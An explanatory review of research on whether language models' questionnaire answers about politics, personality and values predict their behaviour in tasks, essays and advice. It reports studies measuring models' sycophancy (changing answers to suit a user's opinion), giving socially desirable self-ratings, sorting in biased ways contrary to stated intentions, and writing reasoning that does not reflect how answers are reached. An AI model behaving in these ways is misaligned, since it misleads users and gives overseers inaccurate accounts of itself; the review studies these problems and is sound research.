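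*The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes a similar argument about political tests. The study's instruction-trained model wrote balanced text in response to all 84 open-ended prompts. A forced-choice test would have had to record a position for each one. The model's forced answers might lean left on average even though its ordinary text on the same subjects takes no side.

### Recognising what an item measures

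Models' survey answers are sometimes more consistent than people's. Libovický measured how strongly answers to different questions are related. Mistral scored 2.80 in the set-up where its average answers came closest to Americans', compared with about 1.66 for people. All the models he tested were especially uniform on cultural identity and national pride. He put the whole questionnaire into one conversation, which may have contributed to the consistency because a model can match its answers to earlier ones.

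Such consistency could come from stable values or from a model recognising which items belong together. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They gave eight open models two questionnaires on Schwartz's values and two on the Big Five. They then built a second profile of each model from 104 real queries from chat logs and advice forums, with five ready-made responses to each query.

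The responses came from Value Portrait, a dataset for which 681 people rated how similar each response was to their own thinking and filled in values and personality questionnaires. The dataset tags a response with benevolence if people's benevolence scores had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their similarity ratings for that response.

Song and colleagues did not have the models write replies. They computed how probable each model found the tagged responses, and scored each value or trait c as

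score(c) = average over queries of [average of log P(response | query) over the responses tagged with c]

A model therefore scores high on benevolence if it finds benevolent responses relatively probable.

The two values questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but each correlated at only about 0.3 with the ranking from response probabilities. For personality, the questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other and at 0.26 and 0.11 with the response probabilities, though a ranking of five traits is very coarse. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which responses they found similar to their own thinking, so the queries and the questionnaires measure things that are at least somewhat related.

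The researchers next asked the models whether a given item measures a given value or trait. They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both missed and false identifications and is 1 for perfect recognition. The average F1 was 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires, but 0.09 for the queries with their responses. A questionnaire item such as "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" practically names the trait of agreeableness, unlike a query about whether to bring a girlfriend to a friend's weekly cinema outing.

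Song and colleagues tested whether these cues matter by rewriting 84 questionnaire items to make them less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the trait an item measures explained 0.49 of the variation in ratings before the rewriting and 0.24 after. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 0.53 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. Agreement with the response probabilities rose for both questionnaires. This is the study's best evidence that recognisable wording produces part of the consistency, because the rewritten items were meant to measure the same traits.

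Recognition matters most if the model then gives the socially desirable answer. On the original questionnaires, the models rated themselves high on benevolence and agreeableness and low on power and neuroticism. Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction training, which raised questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the corresponding scores based on response probabilities rose in seven comparisons and fell in five.

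The response probabilities depend on a text's length and style as well as the values it expresses, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length. Responses tagged with the same value received scores that were hardly more similar than those of responses grouped at random. Some of the disagreement with the questionnaires may therefore come from an unreliable behavioural measure.

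### Averaging over formats

Researchers who use questionnaires can reply that much of this variation is noise that they can average out. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed answer options partly because of cost, since its design required millions of answers. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way politically across different questionnaires.

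Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 configurations each, varying the language, instructions, option order and other features. Most models still leaned left-libertarian on average. Averaging can remove some biases completely. For example, a preference for the first position cancels out if each option appears in each position equally often.

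However, averaging can't remove an effect that pushes the answers in the same direction in every format. The score from a format f can be written as

score in format f = b + q + e(f)

where b is the model's position in the use of interest, q is a shift that all the questionnaires share, and e(f) is the effect of the particular format. If the format effects are independent and average zero, the error they leave in the mean of n formats shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The shift q stays the same size however many formats the researcher adds.

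Suppose a model's essays on whether employers should favour citizens are balanced, scoring 0 on a scale from −2 to 2. Questionnaires shift its answers by −1 on average, and its answers vary between formats with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average over 100 formats will be close to −1, with a standard error of 0.08. That average precisely estimates how the model answers questionnaires, but it differs from the essays' score by about one point.

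Recognisable items and the lack of a neutral option could both produce this kind of shift. Agreement between questionnaires can't rule it out, because they may all share it. Song and colleagues found that the two values questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the response probabilities, as one would expect if both questionnaires shared the shift.

Averaging can produce a misleading position. Debevc and colleagues point out that a model ends up at the exact centre of their chart, and so looks moderate, if it answers at random or always picks the first option. A model that always agrees can end up closer to an edge, because the test scores agreement as a political position. They also found that having a model write free text before choosing an option systematically changed its coordinates.

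Better questions can reduce a shared bias that averaging does not remove. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented people and answer a Big Five questionnaire, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction significantly shifted all five traits in all nine models, for a total of 45 shifts. When the models instead compared pairs of statements that were about equally desirable, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

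The paired format recovered the invented personalities slightly less well, though still acceptably for most models. The experiment shows how far a model can distort its ratings when told to, which may be more than it does by default. The pairs make flattering answers harder to give, but they are still questionnaire items, so how well they predict a model's essays or advice must be tested separately.

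### Local and global claims

Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should make local rather than global claims about a model's values. For example, instead of saying that Mistral is left-libertarian, they could say that Mistral 7B v0.1 landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass under ten wordings of a forced-choice prompt. Researchers who want to know what views the model expresses in essays should collect a sample of its essays.

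Models may still have some stable positions. The two models that Röttger and colleagues studied most closely each gave the same answer to some propositions however the prompt presented them. Khan and colleagues also warn against reading their results as proof that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid. Libovický notes that surveys of people assume that answers reflect behaviour, and that nothing guarantees this for language models.

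A local claim still has to generalise a little to be useful, because users phrase the same request differently. A result from ten blog-post prompts is informative only if it would also hold for an eleventh. Even in free text, Mistral contradicted itself on 10 of the 62 propositions. Researchers therefore have to sample many realistic requests from the chosen setting and report how much the answers vary.

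On this view, survey answers could still predict a model's behavior in tasks that resemble a survey. A company might use a model to sort complaints by choosing one of four labels, with no room for comment. That task shares many of the questionnaire's constraints, so the model's survey answers could predict its decisions there better than they predict its essays.

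## The view that transfer depends on the match between question and behaviour

On this view, a survey answer can predict behaviour outside the survey, but only if the question is about that behaviour. If survey answers predict behaviour best in tasks that resemble a survey, researchers might get better predictions by writing questions that closely match the task. Social psychologists reached a similar idea in the 1970s, after decades of studies in which people's stated attitudes hardly predicted what they did.

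### Attitudes and actions in people

The sociologist Richard LaPiere published the best-known early study in 1934. He had travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, only one turned them away. He later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race as guests", and 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

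In LaPiere's study, the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) trace this objection to a critic in the 1970s. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that later readers also misunderstood the study. They say that LaPiere saw an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and that his results cast doubt on whether a questionnaire measures that tendency.

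Other studies had similar results. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had almost no correlation with how much they cheated. Allan Wicker reviewed this research in 1969 and concluded that correlations between attitudes and actions were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". A correlation of 0.30 means that attitudes account for only 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

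Some psychologists thought questionnaires predicted behaviour poorly because people gave socially desirable answers, so they tried to hide what their questions measured. According to Ajzen and colleagues, the few studies that compared disguised and undisguised questions found that undisguised ones predicted behaviour better. This is a reason to be cautious about making questionnaire items harder for language models to recognise, although Song and colleagues got somewhat better agreement with response probabilities that way.

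Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) proposed a different explanation in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*. They described attitudes and behaviour in terms of an action, a target, a context and a time. In the research they reviewed, attitudes predicted behaviour strongly only when at least the action and the target matched. LaPiere asked by letter about Chinese guests in general, whereas the hotel staff had to decide about two particular people in front of them.

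EBSCO's *Attitude-behavior consistency* explains that a researcher should ask about attending religious services, for example, not about religion in general, to predict whether someone will attend them. A general attitude is still useful for predicting a pattern of behaviour. Someone's attitude to religion may be a poor predictor of whether she will be in church this Sunday, but a better predictor of how often she prays, donates and attends over a year.

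Broad personality traits have the same limitation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite research on people in which correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 (4 per cent of the variation in behaviour). For intentions to perform a specific behaviour, the meta-analytic correlation is about 0.47 (22 per cent). A weak link between a model's personality scores and its behaviour in one task could therefore come from the questionnaire's breadth rather than anything peculiar to language models.

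### Broad traits and model behaviour

Much the same team had found such a weak link a year earlier. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They compared the scores with how the models behaved in tasks adapted from psychology experiments, which tested risk-taking, social bias, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). They used research on people to predict the direction of most links between trait and behaviour. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

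About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. This suggests the traits were somewhat related to behaviour, since a 5 per cent significance threshold should produce far fewer significant links by chance. But only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, so human research was little help in predicting the direction. Only one model, Qwen 235B, clearly beat chance, with 82 per cent of all its links in the expected direction.

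When Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply under all three prompting methods, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A persona with strong self-regulation had no reliable effect on risk-taking. In the risk-taking test, models chose how many cards to turn over, so they had no room to use the persona's vocabulary, unlike in the social-media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues studied.

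These results have at least three possible explanations. The traits may have been too broad for the tasks, the models may have needed to see their earlier answers to act on them, or their self-reports may have been only weakly related to their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

### Specific questions in one conversation

They tested 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. For each task they wrote questions about two strategies.

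- Risk-taking: the model plays 20 rounds of a card game, choosing each time how many of 32 cards to turn over. More cards can win more, but a loss card wipes out the round's winnings and adds a penalty. The strategies are loss-averse and gain-seeking play.
- Sycophancy: the model answers 52 moral dilemmas with yes or no, then answers each again after a user suggests the opposite. The score is the share of answers it changes, and the strategies are independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain.
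- Honesty: the model answers 30 factual questions and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then rates it again when shown its answer. The strategies are calibrated confidence, which should match accuracy, and keeping confidence stable.
- Implicit bias: the model assigns group names such as Black and White to words such as "peace" and "violence". The strategies are unbiased sorting and fast, intuitive sorting.

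The questions follow Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that a person's intention depends on her attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure she feels and the control she believes she has, and that the intention then leads to the behaviour. Models rated 13 statements about each strategy from 1 to 7. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast a broad item, "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with a specific one, "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." The specific item names the action, the target and the context. The statements in the experiment also specified a time frame, the next 20 rounds.

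The researchers ran each model with 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature (how random its output is) and random seed. With two strategies, this gave about 54 pairs of scores per model and task. Each pair combined the model's rating of a strategy in the survey with a score for how closely its behaviour followed that strategy. A positive correlation means that a model tends to follow a strategy more closely when it rates that strategy more highly. The correlation doesn't show whether the survey could rank different models.

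The table gives the average correlations for the specific questions. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one kind of session matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task and rating | One conversation | Separate sessions | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
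| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In one conversation, the first three tasks had an average correlation of 0.40, which the researchers consider comparable to the link between intentions and behaviour in people. The strongest correlation between a Big Five trait and each of these tasks was only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task in a single model, three were significant, fewer than expected by chance.

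This supports the principle of correspondence, but the two questionnaires differed in more than specificity. The specific one repeatedly named a strategy just before the task, so it may have acted as a weak instruction to follow that strategy. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and defend it by saying they wanted to test specificity. Their correlations are also calculated across different settings of one model, whereas the human figures are calculated across different people.

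In one check, they subtracted one strategy's rating from the other's in each setting, did the same for behaviour, and correlated the differences. For risk-taking, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46, so a model's play changed more in settings where it favoured bold play more strongly. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.47 to −0.02.

### Why the survey and the task need separate sessions

If a model answers a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation, its ratings are part of the text from which it predicts its next words, so it could behave consistently with them only because they are there. Separate sessions avoid this by starting the task in a new conversation with the same settings and no record of the ratings. This is also closer to ordinary use, because people don't usually give a chatbot a questionnaire before asking it for help.

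Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across the four tasks combined. The link fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. It fell from 0.72 to −0.14 for Qwen 235B, the only model that clearly beat chance in the earlier study. Whether a model's self-reports seem to match its behaviour therefore depends on the questionnaire as well as the session.

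The honesty result also depends on a few models. In separate sessions the correlation was 0.86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.95 for Qwen 235B and 0.97 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but 0.15 or lower for seven of the others. Before averaging, the researchers converted each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This is a standard method, but it increases values near 1 much more than small ones. A correlation of 0.15 stays at about 0.15, while 0.97 becomes 2.09. Even if the other eight models all had correlations of zero, these three would give an average of 0.44 after converting back, compared with a plain average of 0.25. The reported 0.53 is therefore a poor guide to what a typical model would do.

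The negative correlation for implicit bias is also easy to misread, because Kocielnik and colleagues' scoring can produce one even if a model's bias never changes. Suppose a model always sorts words in the same stereotyped way, and rates its intention to sort without bias at 7 and its intention to sort intuitively at 3. Its sorting fits the intuitive strategy better, so the strategy with the lower rating gets the higher score. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the correlation as showing that models sort in a more stereotyped way when they state stronger intentions to avoid bias, perhaps because safety training changes what models say more than the associations they have learned.

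The researchers found a slight positive correlation, 0.16, between differences in ratings and differences in the bias itself. The models did not sort in the unbiased way they endorsed, so anyone who relied on their self-reports would have been misled. But it is much less clear that endorsing unbiased sorting more strongly goes with more bias.

The researchers also tested models with 30 personas instead of changes in settings. The personas included a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. Models' ratings became more consistent between sessions, with the correlation for intentions rising from 0.53 to 0.67, but the link to behaviour did not recover. For honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and for sycophancy it only reached 0.09. However, the researchers had chosen the personas for variety, and most of the descriptions include nothing about risk, confidence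 or deference. Being a discus thrower, for example, has no obvious bearing on how someone would rate their confidence in factual answers. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier failure with agreeable personas, where the prompts described the trait that should have affected the behaviour.

### Stable dispositions and priming

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's ratings and behaviour might match. The first is that the model acquired a stable state in training that shapes both, in which case the match should persist across separate sessions. The second is priming, where the questionnaire's text affects what the model does next, and the match disappears when that text is removed.

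Their average results for sycophancy and risk-taking show how strong priming can be.

| Questionnaire earlier in the conversation | Answers changed to suit the user | Cards turned over per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| On independent judgement / loss-averse play | 0% | 8.1 |
| On deferring when uncertain / gain-seeking play | 43% | 18.9 |

Although no one told the models to follow the strategies they had rated, they almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement. Even after questions about deferring, they were less sycophantic than with no questionnaire. A developer who tested for sycophancy straight after a survey could therefore conclude that a model resists pressure from users, even though it gives in more than half the time without the survey.

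The Big Five questionnaire also changed behaviour, although it doesn't mention users' opinions or card games and its scores predicted almost nothing. A survey can therefore change a model's behaviour even when its scores don't predict that behaviour. This is the best argument for running surveys and behavioural tests in separate sessions, whether the questionnaire is broad or specific.

If a link between survey answers and behaviour remains when the two are tested in separate sessions, it can't come from the model reading its earlier ratings. It may still come from something the sessions share, such as the system prompt, which was one of the settings that varied. Priming alone can't explain why LLaMA 3.3 70B's link was stronger on average when the survey was absent. Perhaps the survey text changed the model's behaviour in a way that weakened the link, but the experiment doesn't show this.

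### Predicting where transfer will occur

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the link between survey answers and behaviour holds for behaviours "anchored outside the immediate prompt", meaning those that depend more on training than on the current conversation. This rule would be useful to developers only if they could use it to tell in advance which survey answers to trust. Otherwise, "anchored" is only a label for the tasks where the link held.

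Behaviour that is consistent from session to session may be a sign of anchoring. Consistency clearly separates implicit bias, the most consistent behaviour, from sycophancy, which was not consistent at all. But honesty and risk-taking were about equally consistent (0.45 and 0.41), and their links to the survey in separate sessions were very different (0.53 and 0.12). Consistent behaviour also doesn't guarantee a match with what models report about themselves, since their implicit bias contradicted their stated intentions.

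The researchers attribute the gap between honesty and risk-taking to differences between models. In their account, models that favour calibrated confidence more strongly also adjust their confidence more reliably. However, they calculated the correlation of 0.53 within each model, so differences between models can't have produced it. When they analysed those differences, they found essentially no relationship for honesty in separate sessions, with a coefficient of −0.07.

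They also propose a ratio,

R = shift in ratings / shift in behaviour

where each shift is the difference between the two strategies in one conversation, measured in standard deviations. R is 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for risk-taking, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. A low value means that the survey text moves behaviour more than it moves the ratings, as priming would. The four values are in the same order as the sizes of the correlations in separate sessions.

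With only four tasks, a random ordering would match one time in 24, and the researchers propose the ratio to interpret results they already had. The match also ignores the sign of the correlations, so implicit bias counts as the strongest link even though the models acted against their stated intentions. A high R might show that a relationship will persist, but a developer would also need to know whether it is positive or negative.

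Researchers could still test the idea properly. They could calculate R for a dozen new tasks, publish predictions about which links will persist in separate sessions and in which direction, and then run those sessions. If the predictions held, anchoring would help predict new results as well as describe existing ones. But calculating R requires running the behavioural task, which the survey was meant to make unnecessary.

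### From laboratory tasks to ordinary requests

The principle of correspondence explains only part of this evidence. The questions about sycophancy predicted behaviour within one conversation but not across separate sessions, although they were just as specific in both cases. The items in Contreras's questionnaire concerned things models actually do, yet they barely predicted the models' writing. A supporter of the principle could reply that the items named no particular request or context. Wordiness was a partial exception, perhaps because it varies less with the request.

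The breadth of the behaviour measured also matters. Like general attitudes in people, a Big Five score might predict a model's average behaviour over hundreds of varied requests even if it can't predict how the model plays one card game. Kocielnik and colleagues found one hint of this when they compared models. Those with higher average neuroticism took less risk on average, as theory predicts. But they compared only 11 models and tested eight pairings of a trait with a task, and another pairing was significant in the wrong direction.

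In all four tasks, the model answers with a number, a single word or a list of labels. It does not advise anyone, and it cannot hedge or reframe the question. Advice needs separate tests that match survey statements to the decisions users face. A model's position may also drift during a long conversation.

Matching a question to advice is harder than matching it to a card game. In the earlier example, an employer is choosing between a citizen and a recent immigrant. A general item about jobs and immigrants leaves out both the action (advising her) and the context (a small firm with a single vacancy). A developer could instead ask the model how strongly it intends to recommend the citizen in such a case. Including more of her situation should make the item a better predictor of the advice, but it also brings the item closer to a request for that advice. The developer would need a separate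 item for each kind of decision, and a rating of the citizen's claim to the job would still not show whether the model will suggest a trial week for both candidates.

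## Whether positions hold in long answers and written reasoning

A model that has to explain its view can qualify its survey answer, avoid taking a side or argue the opposite. Suppose it disagrees with a survey statement that employers should give citizens priority over immigrants, and a user later asks it to write an essay giving its view. The essay could end in at least four ways, shown here with invented conclusions.

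- Same position with reasons: "Employers should hire the best applicant, because nationality tells them nothing about who will do the job well."
- Same position, hedged: "I lean against priority for citizens, though a severe recession might justify it."
- Balanced answer: "Supporters want to protect local workers and critics want equal treatment. It depends which matters more to you."
- Reversal: "When jobs are scarce, employers should hire citizens first, since they have nowhere else to go."

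How far such essays seem to depart from the survey answer depends partly on how a researcher scores them.

### How scoring changes the measured gap

Suppose the model writes 100 essays. It argues for its survey position in 30, hedges that position in 20, stays balanced in 40 and takes the opposite position in 10. The researcher scores the survey position as 1 and the opposite as −1.

| Scoring of hedged and balanced essays | Average essay score | Gap from survey |
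|---|---|---|
| Hedged 0.5, balanced 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both 0 (neutral) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Both left out as missing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Leaving out the hedged and balanced essays makes the gap smaller, because the average then covers only the 40 essays that take a clear side. It also raises the reported share of reversals from 10 to 25 per cent. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how often each outcome occurs.

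### Survey items answered in free text

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) had 11 models respond to 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and a joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They used each statement in its original form, reworded, and rewritten to express the opposite political view. They combined each version with ten prompt openings, one of which asked for a rating from 1 to 5 while the other nine left the model free to write. They ran each prompt three times and collected 88,110 responses.

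A trained classifier labelled the free text as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, the researchers calculated

bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

where A, D and N are the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral responses. They then subtracted the bias for left-wing statements from the bias for right-wing ones and halved the result, which gives a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

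Neutral responses count in the denominator, so they pull the score towards zero. But a model that agrees with every statement, left-wing or right-wing, also scores zero. GPT-4 scored near the centre, and its score alone doesn't show whether it hedged or took positions that cancelled out.

Most of the instruction-trained models leaned left and none of the models was clearly right-wing, as earlier studies with fixed options had broadly found. Asking for a rating shifted the scores considerably from the average for the other openings, but in no consistent direction. The general lean therefore remained when the options were removed, but a model's ratings poorly predicted how strongly its text would lean.

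The classifier was accurate on responses it labelled with high confidence, and Faulborn and colleagues excluded the rest, about a third of the data. Hedged responses are probably among the hardest to classify. If many were excluded, the results overstate how often the models took a clear side.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other comparisons of the two formats, and their results conflict. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects became stronger when models did not have to choose from a list. Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In a spot check for CDEval, an earlier benchmark of cultural values, five of six texts by GPT-4 were balanced, but six texts are too few to estimate how often it takes a side.

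GYROval tested 20 models on 224 scenarios, each with a forced choice between two reasonable courses of action. The models' ranking was fairly stable across topics, languages, temperatures and roles, such as advising someone or judging another person's behaviour, but their scores sometimes shifted by more than 20 per cent of the scale.

GYROval can't show whether this ranking would hold in free text. The ranking's stability could also come from how the options were written and ordered. The second option was longer on average and contained more hedging words, and choosing it usually raised the score. Because the researchers kept the options in a fixed order, a model that favours cautious wording could rank high in every condition whatever its values.

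### Value preferences in short and long answers

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values behind models' short choices with those in their longer arguments. They tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B, each before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should disclose her health status. The dataset links each action to several values. In Emma's case, telling people is linked to honesty and courage, and keeping quiet to privacy and independence. Nair and Wang ranked the values with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players from the results of team games. The values linked to the chosen action count as the winning team, so their ratings rise and the ratings of the other action's values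 fall.

For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma. The prompt told them to begin with arguments for the action they agreed with and to follow their own value preferences in ordering the arguments. GPT-4o then assigned values to each argument from a list of 301. The researchers scored each value as

preference = −average of (position of the first argument with that value / number of arguments)

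Values that tend to come up earlier score higher. For example, if privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and the sixth of ten in another, its score is −0.4.

The models' preferences in short answers correlated only weakly with those in long answers, whether the long answers contained 5, 10 or 20 arguments. Assistant training improved the correlation only modestly. The long answers also didn't agree well with each other. Preferences from answers with 5 arguments matched poorly with those from answers with 10 or 20, while those from 10 and 20 were closer, particularly for the everyday dilemmas. The models were less consistent on 63 OpinionQA questions about subjects such as crime and automation.

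These results don't show that the models changed their decisions. A model could defend the same action in both formats and still get two different value rankings, because each action involves several values and the arguments may stress any of them. The rankings also come from different methods: one uses the dataset's value labels, and the other uses labels assigned by GPT-4o. OLMo's rankings agreed poorly even between repeated long answers to the same prompts.

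In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) scored models' short and free answers on the same ten Schwartz values. They gave 5,144 situations to open models in 35 configurations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote a concise answer of their own without seeing the listed responses. For the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but 0.43 between ratings and free answers.

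A separate 40-item values questionnaire barely correlated with the free answers (0.037 across 14 configurations). Ratings of responses to the same situations correlated with them much more strongly, as the principle of correspondence would predict. A model's answers can still change a lot within one situation. GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but another response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

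Chetvergov and colleagues detected no values in almost half of the free answers with their main scoring method, but detected some in 97 per cent with another. They treat an answer without detected values as missing, not neutral. Because too many answers were missing, they could not conclude that any model's ratings and free answers share a value profile, so the correlation of 0.43 is provisional.

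### Stated values, reasoning and advice

Writing out its reasoning first might help a model act on the values it states. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* by giving each model three tasks in VALDI, a framework built on 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice. They adapted the scenarios from existing datasets, paraphrased them with GPT-4o and removed any explicit mention of values.

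- Stating values: the model says whether advice in this scenario should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values.
- Fast dialogue: it replies to the user directly.
- Slow dialogue: it writes four steps of reasoning and then replies.

An LLM judge identified the values in each text and whether the text encouraged or discouraged them. On 240 examples, its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

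The main measure, the alignment rate, is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels (encourage, neutral, discourage). The table shows it for 500 scenarios.

| Model | Fast | Slow | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

The replies matched the stated values better than random labels would, but far from perfectly. In three of the four models, reasoning made the match worse. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make the model act accordingly.

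A second measure indicates how large the effect is. With the labels coded as 1, 0 and −1, the alignment distance is

distance = (sum of |stated − expressed| over the ten values) / 20

For GPT-4o on all the scenarios, it was 0.1685 for fast replies and 0.1785 for slow ones. Multiplying by 20 gives 3.37 and 3.57 steps per scenario, where one step is, for example, the difference between encouraging a value and staying neutral. Reasoning added only a fifth of a step. This is good evidence that reasoning did not help GPT-4o, but not that it did much harm.

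Both measures score a value as neutral if the reply never mentions it. If a model says its advice should encourage six values and its reply expresses only three of them, the distance grows by three steps, even though the reply contradicts none of the six. Such omissions could account for much of the gap.

The alignment rate can also be low for a value that a model almost always endorses. Rakshit and colleagues note that GPT-4o often endorsed benevolence and self-direction but scored close to random on both. If a model answers that advice should encourage benevolence in 94 of 100 scenarios, stay neutral in 5 and discourage it in 1, and its replies encourage it in all 100, the replies match the answers 94 per cent of the time. However, the F1 scores for the three labels are 0.97, 0 and 0, which average 0.32.

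Three further measures compare the values in the reasoning with those in the reply. Survival is the share of values in the reasoning that reach the reply, suppression is the share that don't, and emergence is how often a value absent from the reasoning appears in the reply. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning and then dropped them from the reply. It kept security and universalism more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training models to give socially acceptable answers may cause this. But a good adviser might also consider how exciting it would be to quit a job, then recommend staying until another offer arrives without mentioning the excitement.

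The researchers then tried to close the gap with an automated auditor, which compared GPT-4o's reply with its stated values, planned corrections and had the reply rewritten. On 500 scenarios, rewriting the fast reply raised the alignment rate from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round and 0.577 after two. The distance fell from 0.168 to 0.108. Revising only the reasoning and generating a new reply from it had little effect. The rate was 0.432 for the original slow replies, 0.431 after one round and 0.444 after two. Revising both the reasoning and the reply gave rates of 0.533 after one round and 0.521 after two.

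Some of the gain from rewriting was built in, because the auditor used the same method to detect values as the final scoring and kept only rewrites that did not lower the score. But in blind comparisons, human judges also found the rewritten replies closer to the stated values than the fast replies in 68 per cent of cases after one round and 65 per cent after two, excluding ties. A developer could therefore use stated values as a target when editing a model's advice, but this doesn't make those values a better predictor of what the model would have written without the edit.

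### Why stated reasons may not explain an answer

A model can write a convincing justification that played no part in its answer. If it answers before giving its reasons, it might have defended another option just as fluently. Reasons written before the answer can affect it, but so can influences that don't appear in them, such as a preference for whichever option is labelled A. Rakshit and colleagues cite earlier work showing that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches a decision.

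Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The revisions to GPT-4o's reasoning come close to such a test. The revisions hardly changed the alignment rate, which suggests that GPT-4o's replies depended only loosely on the values in its reasoning. They did have some effect, because human judges preferred the new replies in 57 to 60 per cent of comparisons.

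Chetvergov and colleagues found something similar for ratings. They predicted instruction-trained models' ratings from the models' internal signals just before the first word of an answer. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.81 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.87 for predictions from signals in the answer itself. Much of what determines a rating is therefore present before the model writes anything, although the result doesn't show how the model arrives at the rating.

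If a model explains its survey answer in the same reply, the explanation will probably support that answer, regardless of what led the model to choose it. An essay written in a separate session is therefore a better test of whether the model takes the same position in longer writing.

### Whether long answers are better evidence

Most studies that use language models to simulate public opinion still rely on fixed options. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, looked at 53 simulation studies and found that only 11 included any free text and only 4 relied mainly on it. They argue for using more free text, drawing on decades of research on human surveys. Free-text questions can bring up views the researchers didn't list, avoid steering respondents towards the listed ones, and show how respondents understood the question. The reasons a simulated person gives also help researchers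 judge whether the model simulates that person accurately.

Ma and colleagues want to reproduce the variety of human opinion, so they welcome varied answers. But this variety makes a single model's essays harder to predict. For that kind of prediction, the main advantage of free text is that the model can hedge or decline to take a side, as it can in ordinary use.

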